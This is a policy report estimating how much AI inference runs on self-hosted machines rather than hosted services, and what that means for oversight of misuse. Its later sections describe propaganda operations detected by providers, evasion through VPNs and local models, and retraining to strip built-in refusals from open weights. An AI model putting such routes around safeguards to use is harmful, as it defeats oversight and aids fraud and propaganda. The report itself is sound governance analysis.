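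Companies' past plans have been a poor guide to their later use. In August 2023, Predibase, which sold tools for customizing open models, surveyed 150 executives, data scientists and engineers. According to Keenable, nearly 77% either didn't use commercial language models beyond prototypes or didn't plan to. That November, Menlo found that closed models made up more than 85% of those in production. The two samples differed, and some of Predibase's respondents may have had no models in production. Still, if most of them had wanted to build on open models instead, Menlo's later surveys should show a large shift, but the open share was only 19% a year later.

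Companies also turned to Chinese models after expressing reluctance to use Chinese companies' APIs, which Menlo listed in mid-2025 among the reasons open models weren't gaining. In November 2025, Chinese models accounted for about 10% of American companies' open-model use. By September 2026, they accounted for 89% of the spending on open models, with Moonshot's Kimi alone at 61%. Spending exaggerates the change somewhat, because Kimi is expensive for an open model. Companies may also have always minded the Chinese servers more than the models, since American hosts offer the same weights.

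Companies' AI budgets, by contrast, were too low. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), a commentary on Menlo's report, says that the average enterprise spent about 2.5 times as much on AI as it had planned. If companies misjudge their AI spending by this much, their predictions about where their AI will run a year from now deserve little weight.

### Reasons for self-hosting and against it

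In Mozilla's survey, developers gave cost and privacy as their top reasons for choosing a model. Buyers also named licensing terms (31%) and ownership (26%), which both concern control. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), from the Open Source Initiative, a group that promotes open-source software, gives the ability to inspect and modify a model as another reason. Regulation also matters, as Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads.

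Most of these are stronger reasons to use open weights than to self-host. A host can offer an open model, often for less than the customer would spend to run it. A host inside the country can satisfy a rule against foreign processing. Even companies that want to change a model's weights usually get help. Menlo found that 10% of AI developers had further trained a model in 2026, up from 6% a year before, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its own model on a Chinese open one and used Fireworks to run it during training.

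Privacy is the reason most specific to self-hosting. In Stack Overflow's survey, 81% of respondents agreed that they had concerns about the security and privacy of data when using AI agents. Yet 82% of those who used ready-made agents and assistants had used ChatGPT, so worry alone evidently doesn't lead most people to self-host. Some executives in a16z's survey even gave data security as a reason to prefer closed models, which surprised Wang and colleagues. These executives may trust a large developer's security staff more than their own, or have contracts that limit what the developer can keep.

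In SlashData's survey, developers who used open models complained mainly about operating them. Common difficulties were deployment and scaling, maintenance and updates, and managing infrastructure and its costs, while model performance was among the least common. A hosting provider would do this operating work for them, so the answers suggest that a good number of these developers were self-hosting or had tried to.

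Menlo's respondents in mid-2025 gave more weight to performance. One had started with Llama and DeepSeek for trial projects but moved entirely to closed models because the open ones "couldn't keep up". SlashData asked only users of open models what was difficult about them, so its survey would have missed people who had given up on these models because of their quality.

The surveys also disagree about whether a lack of skilled staff holds back the use of open models. Executives told a16z that a shortage of AI specialists was one reason they preferred closed models. SlashData argues that neither money nor expertise can be the main barrier, because large companies have more of both but are no more likely to get open models into production. Among professional developers who use closed models, the share who have reached production rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at companies with more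 than 1,000 employees, while the share for open models stays between 53% and 57%.

That inference is fairly weak, because a large company has more engineers but also more users to serve, stricter security reviews and more applications competing for the same specialists. It can also negotiate better terms with a developer of closed models, which reduces its need for an alternative. The flat line is consistent with a shortage of staff, a lack of good tools, or large companies preferring to buy.

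Idle machines make self-hosting harder to justify on cost. In VentureBeat's survey, 81% of organizations running AI in production said the GPUs they used sat idle at least half the time. Wang and colleagues found that executives saw the total costs of open and closed models converging, which removes another reason to self-host.

### Why surveys and logs disagree

Open models' share of use on Databricks is much higher when measured by companies than by tokens. By March 2024, 76% of the companies using language models on its platform had chosen at least one open model. In July 2026, open-weight models accounted for 7.3% of the tokens in its gateway's records. The figures are more than two years apart and come from different records, but a collapse in the number of companies using open models is unlikely to explain the gap, because those models became better and cheaper in that time.

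Surveys that count people or companies give light users as much weight as heavy ones, although use is very uneven both within companies and between them. Blake reports a 281-fold difference in spending between the median enterprise AI user and one at the 99th percentile. SaaStr notes that the median enterprise overspent its AI plan by about 20%, while a few heavy users raised the average to 2.5 times the plan.

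McKinsey's survey would count a company as a user of open models whether it ran all its AI on its own machines or only a small fraction. For example, a software company might have 50 programmers who each use 24 million tokens a day on a hosted model, the average at Meta. It might also run a small open model on its own server to sort 10,000 customer emails a day, at 500 tokens each. The local model would handle 5 million tokens a day and the hosted one 1.2 billion, so the local share would be 0.4%.

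Surveys and logs differ even when both measure tokens. Menlo's 19% for September 2026 lies between Databricks' 7.3% in July and 30.9% in November, but is far below the 56% that Vercel recorded in August. Menlo and Databricks both cover mostly established companies, so Menlo's estimate is at least plausible for the companies it covers.

Surveys can undercount local use as well. An executive may not know that an engineer runs Ollama on a work laptop, or that a supplier's product contains an open model. In VentureBeat's survey, 27% of respondents didn't know, or couldn't say with confidence, which of their organization's models were open-weight. Most of the organizations that ran open-weight models couldn't say whether any came from a Chinese developer.

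## Combining the evidence: an estimate of the share and its growth

Inference on owned machines probably made up about 0.4% of the world's AI tokens in mid-2026. Adding self-hosting on rented machines raises the figure to about 0.9%, and adding open-weight models on hosts such as Fireworks raises it to about 11%. The ranges around these estimates are wide because several of the inputs are guesses.

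### How many tokens the world processes

The most widely cited world total comes from Exponential View, a research group founded by the technology writer Azeem Azhar. In May 2026, Epoch AI quoted the group's estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). According to The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, Exponential View's June report put the total much higher, at more than 30 quadrillion a month, or about 11.6 billion a second, which was 14 times as much as a year earlier.

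The two figures are compatible if the first describes early 2026. At 14-fold growth a year, 13.3 quadrillion a month becomes 30 quadrillion in under four months.

Other totals are lower. *AI Token Demand is Shattering Forecasts* (Kindig, 2026) puts the total at 370 trillion tokens a day in July and quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate from May of 5.6 quadrillion a month, or 187 trillion a day. The Goldman figure must be too low. Google alone was processing 3.2 quadrillion a month in May, or 107 trillion a day, and China's use had passed 140 trillion a day, according to *Today, the token economy is emerging* (Hale, 2026). Those two figures should barely overlap, and they add up to 247 trillion a day.

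This estimate uses a world total of 1,000 trillion tokens a day. Such totals generally count both input and output, so the local figures must include both. The totals also leave out most local use. Thompson (2026), who tracks token volumes by company, calls on-device inference "the key uncounted volume". The denominator for the shares below is therefore the world total plus uncounted local tokens.

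### Tokens from owned machines

If 10 million people each ran 200,000 tokens a day through a model at home, they would process 2 trillion tokens a day, or about 23 million a second. That would be 0.5% of the older world total and 0.2% of the newer one. With eight input tokens for each output token, each person's 200,000 tokens would include about 22,000 of output, which a GB10 desktop running Qwen3.8 27B would take 34 minutes to generate.

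The full estimate has three parts: people who run a model on a personal machine, devices with built-in models, and organizations' own servers.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People running their own model on a given day | 1 million | 5 million | 20 million | Guess, guided by a survey and card counts |
| Tokens a day for each | 20,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | Guess |
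| Devices using a built-in model on a given day | 60 million | 200 million | 400 million | Guess, from about 600 million capable phones |
| Tokens a day for each | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | Guess |
| H100-equivalents on organizations' premises | 1 million | 1.6 million | 2.4 million | Rough estimate from chip ownership |
| Utilization for language models | 0.1% | 1.25% | 10% | Guess |
| Tokens a day per H100-equivalent at full load | 140 million | 140 million | 140 million | Calculated from server tests |
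| **Total tokens a day** | **0.2 trillion** | **3.9 trillion** | **44 trillion** | |

The estimated number of people running local models is only loosely based on evidence. About 4% of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey reported using Ollama in the past year. If the same share held for the roughly 30 million software engineers that Epoch AI estimates there are worldwide, 1.2 million of them would be users. Fewer would run it on any given day, but that count leaves out people who use other software or don't program. In the high case, the number of people equals the estimated number of gaming cards with 16 GB or more of memory.

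A few heavy users can dominate the average. An agent that generates 400,000 tokens overnight, with 25 input tokens for each output token, processes about 10 million tokens. If one local user in 100 ran such an agent every night, this would add 100,000 tokens a day to the average. Hosted use can be even more uneven. Thompson lists a single OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, the amount that 200,000 local users would use in the central case.

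For organizations' servers, utilization is the product of three fractions: the share of chips that run language models, the share of time those chips are busy, and their output while busy as a share of their output at full load. The central case uses 25%, 25% and 20%, with the last figure allowing for small batches. The low case uses 10% for all three, and the high case uses 50%, 50% and 40%.

The full-load figure comes from the eight-chip B200 server, which can process about 2.6 billion tokens a day with Kimi K2.6. Each B200 counts as roughly 2.3 H100-equivalents. A server running a smaller model would produce more tokens, and one with older chips would probably produce fewer.

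In the central case, on-premises servers process 2.8 trillion tokens a day. That would be enough for about 117,000 people using AI as heavily as Meta's employees, or for 28 million office workers using 100,000 tokens a day each. Neither number seems absurd worldwide, though the second looks high given how few companies appear to run their own models.

The estimate leaves out AI developers' own staff. Meta's employees used 2 trillion tokens a day in the spring, and the company has since turned to its in-house model, Muse Spark, according to The AI Daily Brief's *How Big Is the AI Economy?* (2026). If all of that use moved to Meta's own servers, it would technically count as inference on an organization's own machines and raise the central estimate by half. But Meta is one of the companies that serve models to the public, so a regulator would learn little from the move about how much use is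 shifting away from those companies.

### Rented machines and other hosts

No one seems to have counted the rented chips on which customers run their own models. The central case assumes 400,000 H100-equivalents at 10% utilization, which gives 5.6 trillion tokens a day. Utilization is higher than for owned servers because customers can stop renting machines they don't need. The low case assumes 100,000 at 2%, and the high case 1.5 million at 30%.

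Comparing rental costs with total spending on generative AI provides a check. The Business Engineer puts the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract at about $2.40 an hour, so 400,000 of them would cost $8.4 billion a year. That is about 5% of the $175 billion a year that Exponential View estimates customers outside China were spending on generative AI. The high case would cost about $32 billion, or 18%, which is hard to believe for an activity that most companies seem to avoid.

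The broad definition also includes hosts other than the major developers. The low case counts only the 40 trillion tokens a day that Fireworks reported. The central case is 100 trillion, close to Menlo Ventures' figure for American companies' use of open-weight models. The high case is 250 trillion. It allows for large unpublished volumes at Amazon and Microsoft, and treats DeepSeek's and Moonshot's own services as outside the major developers.

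| What counts as "outside" | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned machines only (narrow) | 0.02% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Owned and rented machines (middle) | 0.05% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Also other hosts (broad) | 4% | 11% | 32% |

The true values are unlikely to be near either end because the low and high cases require all the inputs to be wrong in the same direction. The gap between the middle and broad meanings is robust. In the central case, about nine tenths of the "outside" tokens still pass through a host that could read and refuse the requests.

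### Which input matters most

The next table shows how the estimate changes when one input varies and the others stay at their central values. It covers the narrow meaning, for which the central estimate is 0.39%.

| Input changed | Range tested | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization of on-premises chips | 0.1% to 10% | 0.13% to 2.3% |
| World total | 370 trillion a day instead of 1,000 trillion | 1.0% |
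| People running their own model | 1 million to 20 million | 0.35% to 0.54% |
| Number of on-premises chips | 1 million to 2.4 million | 0.28% to 0.53% |
| Tokens per built-in device | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.35% to 0.53% |
| Tokens per person running a model | 20,000 to 300,000 | 0.35% to 0.49% |
| Devices using a built-in model | 60 million to 400 million | 0.35% to 0.45% |

Utilization affects the estimate far more than any other input. Better counts of phones, laptops or downloads would hardly improve the estimate, but a survey asking a few hundred companies how many tokens their own servers process each day could narrow its range a great deal. Companies can read that number from their serving software, so the question would be easier to answer than most that surveys now ask.

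The estimate of the world total could also be too low. If tokens kept growing 14-fold a year after June, the total would have tripled by late November, and local use would have had to triple as well to keep its share.

### Published estimates

There seems to be no published estimate of the share of tokens that people process on their own machines. The nearest is for open-source models, most of which Tunguz assumed were hosted. In *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, Tunguz (2025) roughly estimated that open-source inference made up 1–3% of the world total in September 2025, far below this report's estimate of 11% for the broad meaning.

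Most of the difference arises because Tunguz left Together AI and five similar companies out of the open-source count. The calculation assumed 88 trillion tokens a day worldwide, including 12 trillion from these six companies, but counted only 5% of Google's traffic, or 1.65 trillion tokens, as open-source. Tunguz describes Together AI's traffic as open-source too. If the same is true of the other five, the share becomes about 16%. Some of the inputs were admittedly guesses, including 33 trillion a day for Microsoft's cloud, so the corrected share isn't reliable either.

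Activant Capital says OpenRouter handles 5–10% of the world's tokens, which also doesn't fit the world totals. It says Fireworks handles 25 trillion tokens a day, about nine times OpenRouter's volume. OpenRouter would then handle about 2.8 trillion a day and the world between 28 and 56 trillion, well below Google's traffic alone. OpenRouter's 30 trillion a day in November 2026 would be 3% of a world total of 1,000 trillion, and less if that total has grown since June.

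Two other publications estimate how much inference *could* run locally. In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues count 70–80 million PCs and Macs with AI accelerators in the United States. They calculate that using local devices would add 30–40% to the country's usable inference capacity, so these devices would make up 23–29% of the enlarged total. In this report's central case, personal machines and built-in models together process only 0.1% of the world's tokens. The 23–29% is potential capacity, and Dunnmon and colleagues want tax breaks and procurement rules to encourage companies to use it.

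*AI beyond data centers* (2025), by the consultancy Access Partnership, makes a similar case on a global scale. It forecasts that data centers will meet only 14.1 of the 32.8 units of computing that inference will require in 2030. If devices filled the whole gap, they would do 57% of inference computing. But that figure measures the expected shortage, and much of that demand might go unmet.

### What local use must do to gain share

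Local use can grow quickly and still lose share, because hosted use is growing quickly too:

**share after t years = starting share × (local growth factor ÷ total growth factor)^t**

If total token use grows tenfold a year, local token use must also grow tenfold to keep its share. Downloads of the main open models grew sixfold in the year to March 2026. If local token use grew at that rate, it would be 36 times as large after two years, but its share would have fallen from 0.39% to 0.14%.

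The total's growth rate is uncertain. Exponential View's estimate of 14-fold growth is the highest of the main estimates, and Epoch AI uses about tenfold. Google's token volume across all its products grew sevenfold in the year to May 2026. Its customers' direct use of its models grew more slowly, by a factor of about 4.5, from 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 (Google, 2025) to nearly 32 billion a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

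Forecasters expect a slowdown. Goldman forecasts 120 quadrillion tokens a month in mid-2030, up from 1.7 quadrillion in mid-2025, which implies 2.3-fold growth a year. Amir (2026) reports another forecast in *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate*, from 5 billion tokens a second now to 317 billion by 2030, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. Such forecasts have a poor record. Dell expected the world to process 1 quadrillion tokens in 2028, then later raised its forecast to 57 quadrillion. By Kindig's count, the annual rate had already reached 135 quadrillion by July 2026.

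The table shows where a share of 0.39% would end up after two years:

| Local growth a year | Total grows 2.5-fold | Total grows 4.5-fold | Total grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 0.56% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| 6-fold | 2.2% | 0.69% | 0.14% |
| 12-fold | 9.0% | 2.8% | 0.56% |

Local hardware is growing too slowly to keep up with tenfold annual growth in tokens by itself. The number of AI PCs will at most roughly double in 2026, and the number of iPhones with built-in models is probably growing by less than 50% a year. Dell's AI server revenue nearly quadrupled, but much of that hardware seems to go to clouds, and spending outside the cloud fell slightly in the most recent quarter for which a split was published. Even if the number of local machines doubled each year, the average machine would have to process five times as many tokens each year to keep up.

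That is possible, since most capable machines run a language model for a few minutes a day or not at all, but there is little sign of it yet. On this evidence, the narrow share has more likely fallen than risen over the past year, even though the number of local tokens has almost certainly increased.

The broad share has probably risen. EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's weekly volume was already 20 times its January level by early September. The combined share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on OpenRouter fell from 72% to 33% in a year. One reason for caution is that Fireworks' traffic grew more slowly than Exponential View's world total. It rose from 10 trillion tokens a day in October 2025 to 40 trillion in mid-July, or about sixfold a year.

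### What could reverse the trend

A shortage of hosted capacity could lead users to run models on their own machines. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Some providers have already rationed use. The AI Daily Brief, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that in March Google limited how much Meta and other large customers could use Gemini. Anthropic has cut quotas at busy hours.

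Higher prices would follow, but their direct effect on the local share would be small. Exponential View estimates that a 10% price cut leads customers to use 12–18% more tokens. If the reverse also holds, a 20% price rise would reduce hosted use by roughly a quarter. If nobody switched, the local share would then rise from 0.39% to about 0.5%. It would rise further only if people moved their work off hosted services, which the shortage also makes harder. Amazon's cloud raised the price of reserved AI chips by 20%, which affects customers who self-host on rented machines. Apple raised device prices by up to 15% because of memory costs.

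Azhar expects data center operators to keep their strong position whichever models win. In an interview published as Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, he called hosting the real choke point because open models need chips just as closed ones do. He also noted that the companies said to have moved 90% of their use to open models are technically advanced, such as Shopify, Airbnb and Coinbase. If even these companies mostly rent hosted capacity, ordinary companies are unlikely to build their own soon.

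Better small models could move many everyday questions onto devices. Dunnmon and colleagues report that sending each query to the smallest local model able to answer it, and to the cloud only when none can, would cut costs by 59%. But questions account for a shrinking share of all tokens, and Goldman expects agents to account for about 84% in 2030. In 2025, the best local model could answer 71% of single questions. If local models handled that share of non-agent tokens in 2030, they would still process only 11% of all tokens. Reaching even 11% would require nearly everyone to use a system that routes queries this way.

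Agents that run all day could change the estimate more than any of these. A multi-turn chat about code takes about 3,400 tokens, while an agent's coding task takes about 4.2 million, according to figures in Exponential View's report. One such task uses as many tokens as a local user in the central case uses in six weeks. If a million home machines each processed 10 million tokens a night, they would add 10 trillion a day and raise the narrow share from 0.39% to 1.4%. Five million machines would raise it to about 5%.

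Those percentages would hold only if the hosted total stayed constant, but the same agents are increasing it. Local use gains share only if agents move to home machines faster than they spread in the cloud. For now, hosted models are better at long tasks, which makes that less likely.

### Counting only the more capable models

A token from a phone's text summarizer and one from a trillion-parameter model count equally in these shares, but a regulator concerned about serious misuse would care much more about the second. Exponential View adjusts for this by multiplying a model's output tokens by its score on a capability index, and calls the result quality-adjusted output tokens. From January 2025 to April 2026, raw output tokens grew about 30-fold and quality-adjusted tokens grew 33- to 59-fold, depending on the index.

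This adjustment suits economics better than oversight. The best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen from 112 to 158, so multiplying by the score gives a model at the top of that range only 1.4 times the weight of one at the bottom. The difference in what they can do is far larger. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so ratios between scores mean little.

A threshold avoids the problem by counting only tokens from models that score above a certain level. The table uses thresholds of 145, which is about the score of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a model that fits on a gaming graphics card, and 150, which is the score of GPT-5. Kimi K2.6, which is much larger than the Qwen model, scores slightly above 150.

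| Trillions of tokens a day, central case | All models | 145 or higher | 150 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People running their own model | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Built-in models | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Organizations' own servers | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | 3.9 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Share of all the world's tokens | 0.39% | 0.18% | 0.07% |

The splits are assumptions. About a quarter of downloads are for models with 10 billion parameters or more, so the table includes a quarter of personal use at the lower threshold and 2% at the higher one. For organizations' servers, the assumed shares are 60% and 25%, since many companies use small models to sort documents or answer routine questions.

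A threshold also excludes some hosted use, because search summaries and other simple jobs often run on small models. If 60% of hosted tokens came from models at 145 or above and 40% from models at 150 or above, the local share would be 0.3% at the first threshold and 0.2% at the second. The share would fall by about half at the higher threshold, rather than by four fifths.

At a threshold of 158, the level of the best closed models in mid-2026, no open-weight model would count. The only local tokens counted would come from closed models that developers install on customers' premises, and there is no public figure for those tokens.

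Which threshold to use depends on the concern. A threshold that rises with the best models shows whether the newest abilities are spreading beyond the serving companies, and local use at that level stays close to zero. For a particular dangerous skill, the threshold should stay fixed. Models that fit on a gaming card usually lag the best models by 6 to 12 months, so some may already have matched GPT-5's score of 150 from August 2025. As card owners switch to these newer models, the number of tokens generated by local models scoring above 150 will rise even if nobody uses local models more.

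## Incident reports and policy analysis: what oversight loses and which controls remain

Models that people run on machines they own or rent probably process less than 1% of the world's AI tokens, but their share of harmful use could be much larger, because people with something to hide have more reason to avoid a company's servers. Most of the evidence on misuse comes from companies that serve models and covers only what happens on their servers.

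### What a serving company can catch

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two covert propaganda campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had closed. The Russian operators ran a fake research organization, the Social Research Center, and recruited people in Latin America who apparently didn't know who was behind it. They mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 articles under those names, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

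The Russian group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for an unknown superior. The group also used it to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, but in most cases OpenAI did not see the group create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports were probably more useful to investigators than the propaganda would have been, because they described the operation from the inside. Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says the case provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If the group had written its reports on a local model, OpenAI would have had no account to close, and investigators would have had only the public website and the forgeries.

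OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another case, in which an investigation of AI-generated social media posts led to a much larger operation. The operation centered on a supposed expert group in Israel, whose website published copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported closing two groups of accounts, probably from China, that were trying to sway American debates about technology policy (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*).

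A company that hosts a model has a chance to catch misuse but may still miss some. OpenAI blocks access from Russia, so the Russian group connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The Iranian group also used VPNs, and its first known article appeared 15 months before OpenAI announced the group's ban.

### Known cases involving self-hosted models

Confirmed cases of misuse on self-hosted models are much harder to find. Puri (2026), a researcher at the think tank RAND, notes in *Small models, big threats* that reports of AI-assisted attacks rarely name the model. Puri's one clear example of a small model in criminal use is DeepNude, a 2019 app that turned ordinary photos of women into fake nudes using a variant of pix2pix, an image model that runs on modest hardware. Copies of the app still circulate, and Puri links them to sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual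 images of a victim.

The DeepNude case shows how long a harmful model can remain in use once copies circulate. But DeepNude is an image model, far simpler than the language models discussed so far. Puri also doesn't estimate how many copies run on offenders' own machines and how many behind websites, whose operators could see the requests.

Crime statistics don't show how much crime involves self-hosted models. Puri cites the FBI's figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email scams in 2023, but that covers all such scams, with or without AI, and criminals ran them long before language models existed. Tests of open-weight models and scans for exposed servers aren't evidence that anyone has committed a crime with a self-hosted model either. The tests show what the models can do, as when Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox, and the scans have found many thousands of exposed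 servers.

### What providers' reports leave out

A provider can report only the misuse it detects on its own service. Suppose there are 100 propaganda operations, of which 80 use hosted models and 20 use only local ones. If providers catch half of the 80, they will publish 40 cases, all involving hosted models. If 40 of the 80 then switch to local models and providers still catch half of those that remain, the next year's reports will contain 20 cases. Misuse will seem to have halved, although there are still 100 operations.

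OpenAI's reports suggest that it sees only part of many operations. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of cases in which people appeared to use several models. One group, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) gives another example, a Chinese influence operator who used more than one model. The reports are evidence that each provider has a partial view, but they don't show that the unseen activity ran on local models, because the other models may also have been hosted.

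The group in the 2025 report, which was probably Russian, returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI disrupted its earlier activity. Losing an account evidently doesn't drive everyone to a local model, perhaps because hosted models are better and easier to use. But OpenAI can notice only the groups that return, so it can't tell how many others switched to local models.

Evidence that doesn't depend on providers would be more informative. Police could record how often they find language models on computers they seize, and security firms could record which models they find inside malicious software. There seems to be no published count of either.

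### The argument that hosted oversight gives defenders time

Those who think oversight through hosting companies still works can point to the small share of use that is local. They can also argue that the most dangerous abilities appear on hosted models first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) develops the second argument in detail, starting from the falling cost of training. The cost of training a model to recognize images in a standard test with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

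Their model has two parts. Better chips provide more operations per dollar, and better algorithms produce more performance per operation:

**performance = algorithmic efficiency applied to (hardware price performance applied to dollars invested)**

When either part improves, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given budget produces better performance, which they call the performance effect. They took both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to training data.

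Suppose only a company spending $100 million can train a model with a certain dangerous ability. If costs fall tenfold, a company with $10 million can train one too. But $100 million now pays for ten times as much effective training, so the biggest spender has probably trained models with abilities that no other company's models have. Unless progress reaches a ceiling, the leaders keep finding new abilities first. In practice, they have also raised their budgets faster than others, which widens the gap.

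Governments can therefore learn about most new dangers by watching a few companies. Pilz and colleagues want governments to build defenses during what they call the "critical period", the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious users. Selected defenders had a similar head start of less than six months in 2026, when they had access to Claude Mythos Preview before any open-weight model could match its ability to build exploits.

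The paper's model has an important limit for local use because it explains how the cost of training falls, and someone who downloads weights pays none of that cost. Pilz and colleagues recognize this and warn that publishing weights spreads a model's abilities immediately and irreversibly. The length of the critical period therefore depends on both how fast costs fall and when a developer that can afford the training chooses to publish the weights.

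A lead also protects less when a weaker model is already good enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software did with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, leaving little room for anyone to stay ahead. Fraud may work the same way, since a criminal gains little from a better voice clone once the current one convinces the victim.

Having the stronger model may not be enough for defense either. Its owner can use it to search software for flaws and fix them, but even a very capable biology model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

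### The argument that share is the wrong measure

Puri argues that policymakers have concentrated on large models while small ones have become dangerous. Puri analyzed the scores of more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard and found that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Other researchers' experiments suggest that small models are persuasive enough to cause harm. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters changed people's political views more than a human control group did. In two others, people recognized fake faces and fake voices only about 60% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for guessing.

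Puri then estimated how much computing power several kinds of harmful campaign would need, including disinformation, voice fraud and fake images. Puri took past cases, divided each into the text, images and audio it required, and measured the work on an Nvidia V100, a data-center chip from 2017. Ten such chips, which cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would provide more computing power than the upper estimate for any of the campaigns. The ordinary business and research tasks that Puri measured, such as transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures, needed more computing power than the campaigns did. A limit on computing power low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop much legitimate work.

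This is good evidence that hardware wouldn't stop such a campaign but weaker evidence that the campaign would succeed. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can run one. A propagandist also needs believable accounts and an audience. OpenAI found that the Iranian group's social media comments attracted few likes or replies, even though the group used a hosted model to write them.

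Local models could account for a large share of misuse even if they process a small share of tokens. If they process 0.4% of the world's tokens, and a local token is 50 times as likely as a hosted one to serve a harmful purpose, they account for about 17% of harmful tokens. At 250 times as likely, they account for about half. Nobody knows the real ratio, and we can't learn it from providers' reports.

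Token counts are also a poor measure of harm. A thousand messages of 300 words come to about 400,000 tokens, which a small desktop could generate overnight. That volume is far too small to affect any estimate of local use, but it could be enough to defraud many people.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a reason to worry less about open weights. Developers increasingly improve results by having a model do more computing when it answers. If the best results require a huge amount of this computing, someone with the weights but few chips can't get those results, so both publishing and stealing weights matter less.

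Hacking tests give some idea of how much this would slow a home user. The UK's AI Security Institute let models use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt to break into a simulated network. If one token in 26 was output, a GB10 desktop running Qwen3.8 27B would take at least four days just to generate the output for an attempt that used all 100 million. At that speed, an attacker could not make a hundred such attempts in a week, but could still make one if willing to wait.

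Ord finds the effects harder to predict if developers use the extra inference during training instead. For example, they could train a model to give in one step the answers that an earlier version reached after long reasoning, then repeat the process. The improvement would then be in the weights, so anyone who downloaded them would get it.

The disagreement arises partly because people are considering different harms. Hosting companies probably still see the first uses of abilities that only the newest models have, especially those that require long runs on many chips. Local models are probably already good enough for fraud, fake images and routine propaganda, so hosting companies' large share of total use offers much less protection against these harms.

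### What people gain from running their own models

Any control on local models also affects people with good reasons to use them. A psychologist can summarize notes about patients without sending them to another company, and a journalist can search leaked documents without leaving a record on someone else's server. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that running a model on the device avoids the security risks of using the internet. According to *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), small models are also cheaper to run and may be easier to audit.

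Local models are more dependable in some ways. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers could do nothing, but a company with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept working. No supplier can raise the price of that copy, retire it or change how it behaves. This matters most to users in countries without a leading AI developer.

Open weights also help oversight. Because Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2, CAISI could test the model on its own servers without needing Z.ai's permission or revealing its private test questions.

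Monitoring the individual requests people send to an AI company is already legally delicate. Ansari considers it closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and considers the law on it underdeveloped. Monitoring local models would require software on people's own computers that recorded what they typed. Few democracies would accept such software, and the people it was meant to catch would remove it.

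### Decisions before release

A developer has full control of an open-weight model only until it publishes the weights. Before then, it can test the model for dangerous abilities, delay the release or keep the weights private. Pilz and colleagues prefer "structured access", in which the developer lets trusted researchers examine the weights without publishing them.

Testing can miss dangerous abilities, and Pilz and colleagues expect some to become apparent only after many people have used a model. A company that hosts the model can then add a filter or withdraw the model, but the developer of a published model can only issue a warning, which may also tell malicious users what to try. Thieves could also steal weights that a developer had decided not to publish.

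Restraint works fully only if every capable developer practices it. Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, and American or European rules affect them mainly through their business in those markets. Still, delaying a release has some value even if another developer eventually publishes a similar model. A three-month delay gives software makers three more months to fix flaws that the model could be used to exploit.

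### Safeguards in the weights

The refusals that developers train into a model still work when it runs on a laptop. They probably stop a lot of casual misuse, because most people never modify a model.

Retraining can remove a model's built-in safeguards, and at home there is no platform to filter answers or suspend accounts. The user also controls the software that limits which tools the model may use.

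Retraining takes some skill, but only one person needs it, because that person can publish the altered weights and anyone else can download them as easily as the original. Developers could try to make refusals harder to remove, but the refusals would have to withstand everyone who tried to remove them for as long as the model stayed useful.

### Repositories, app stores and device makers

Most people get open weights from a few websites, above all Hugging Face. These sites can remove a model, require users to identify themselves, or decline to host altered copies made mainly to answer requests that the original refused. These steps would make such models harder to find, especially for beginners.

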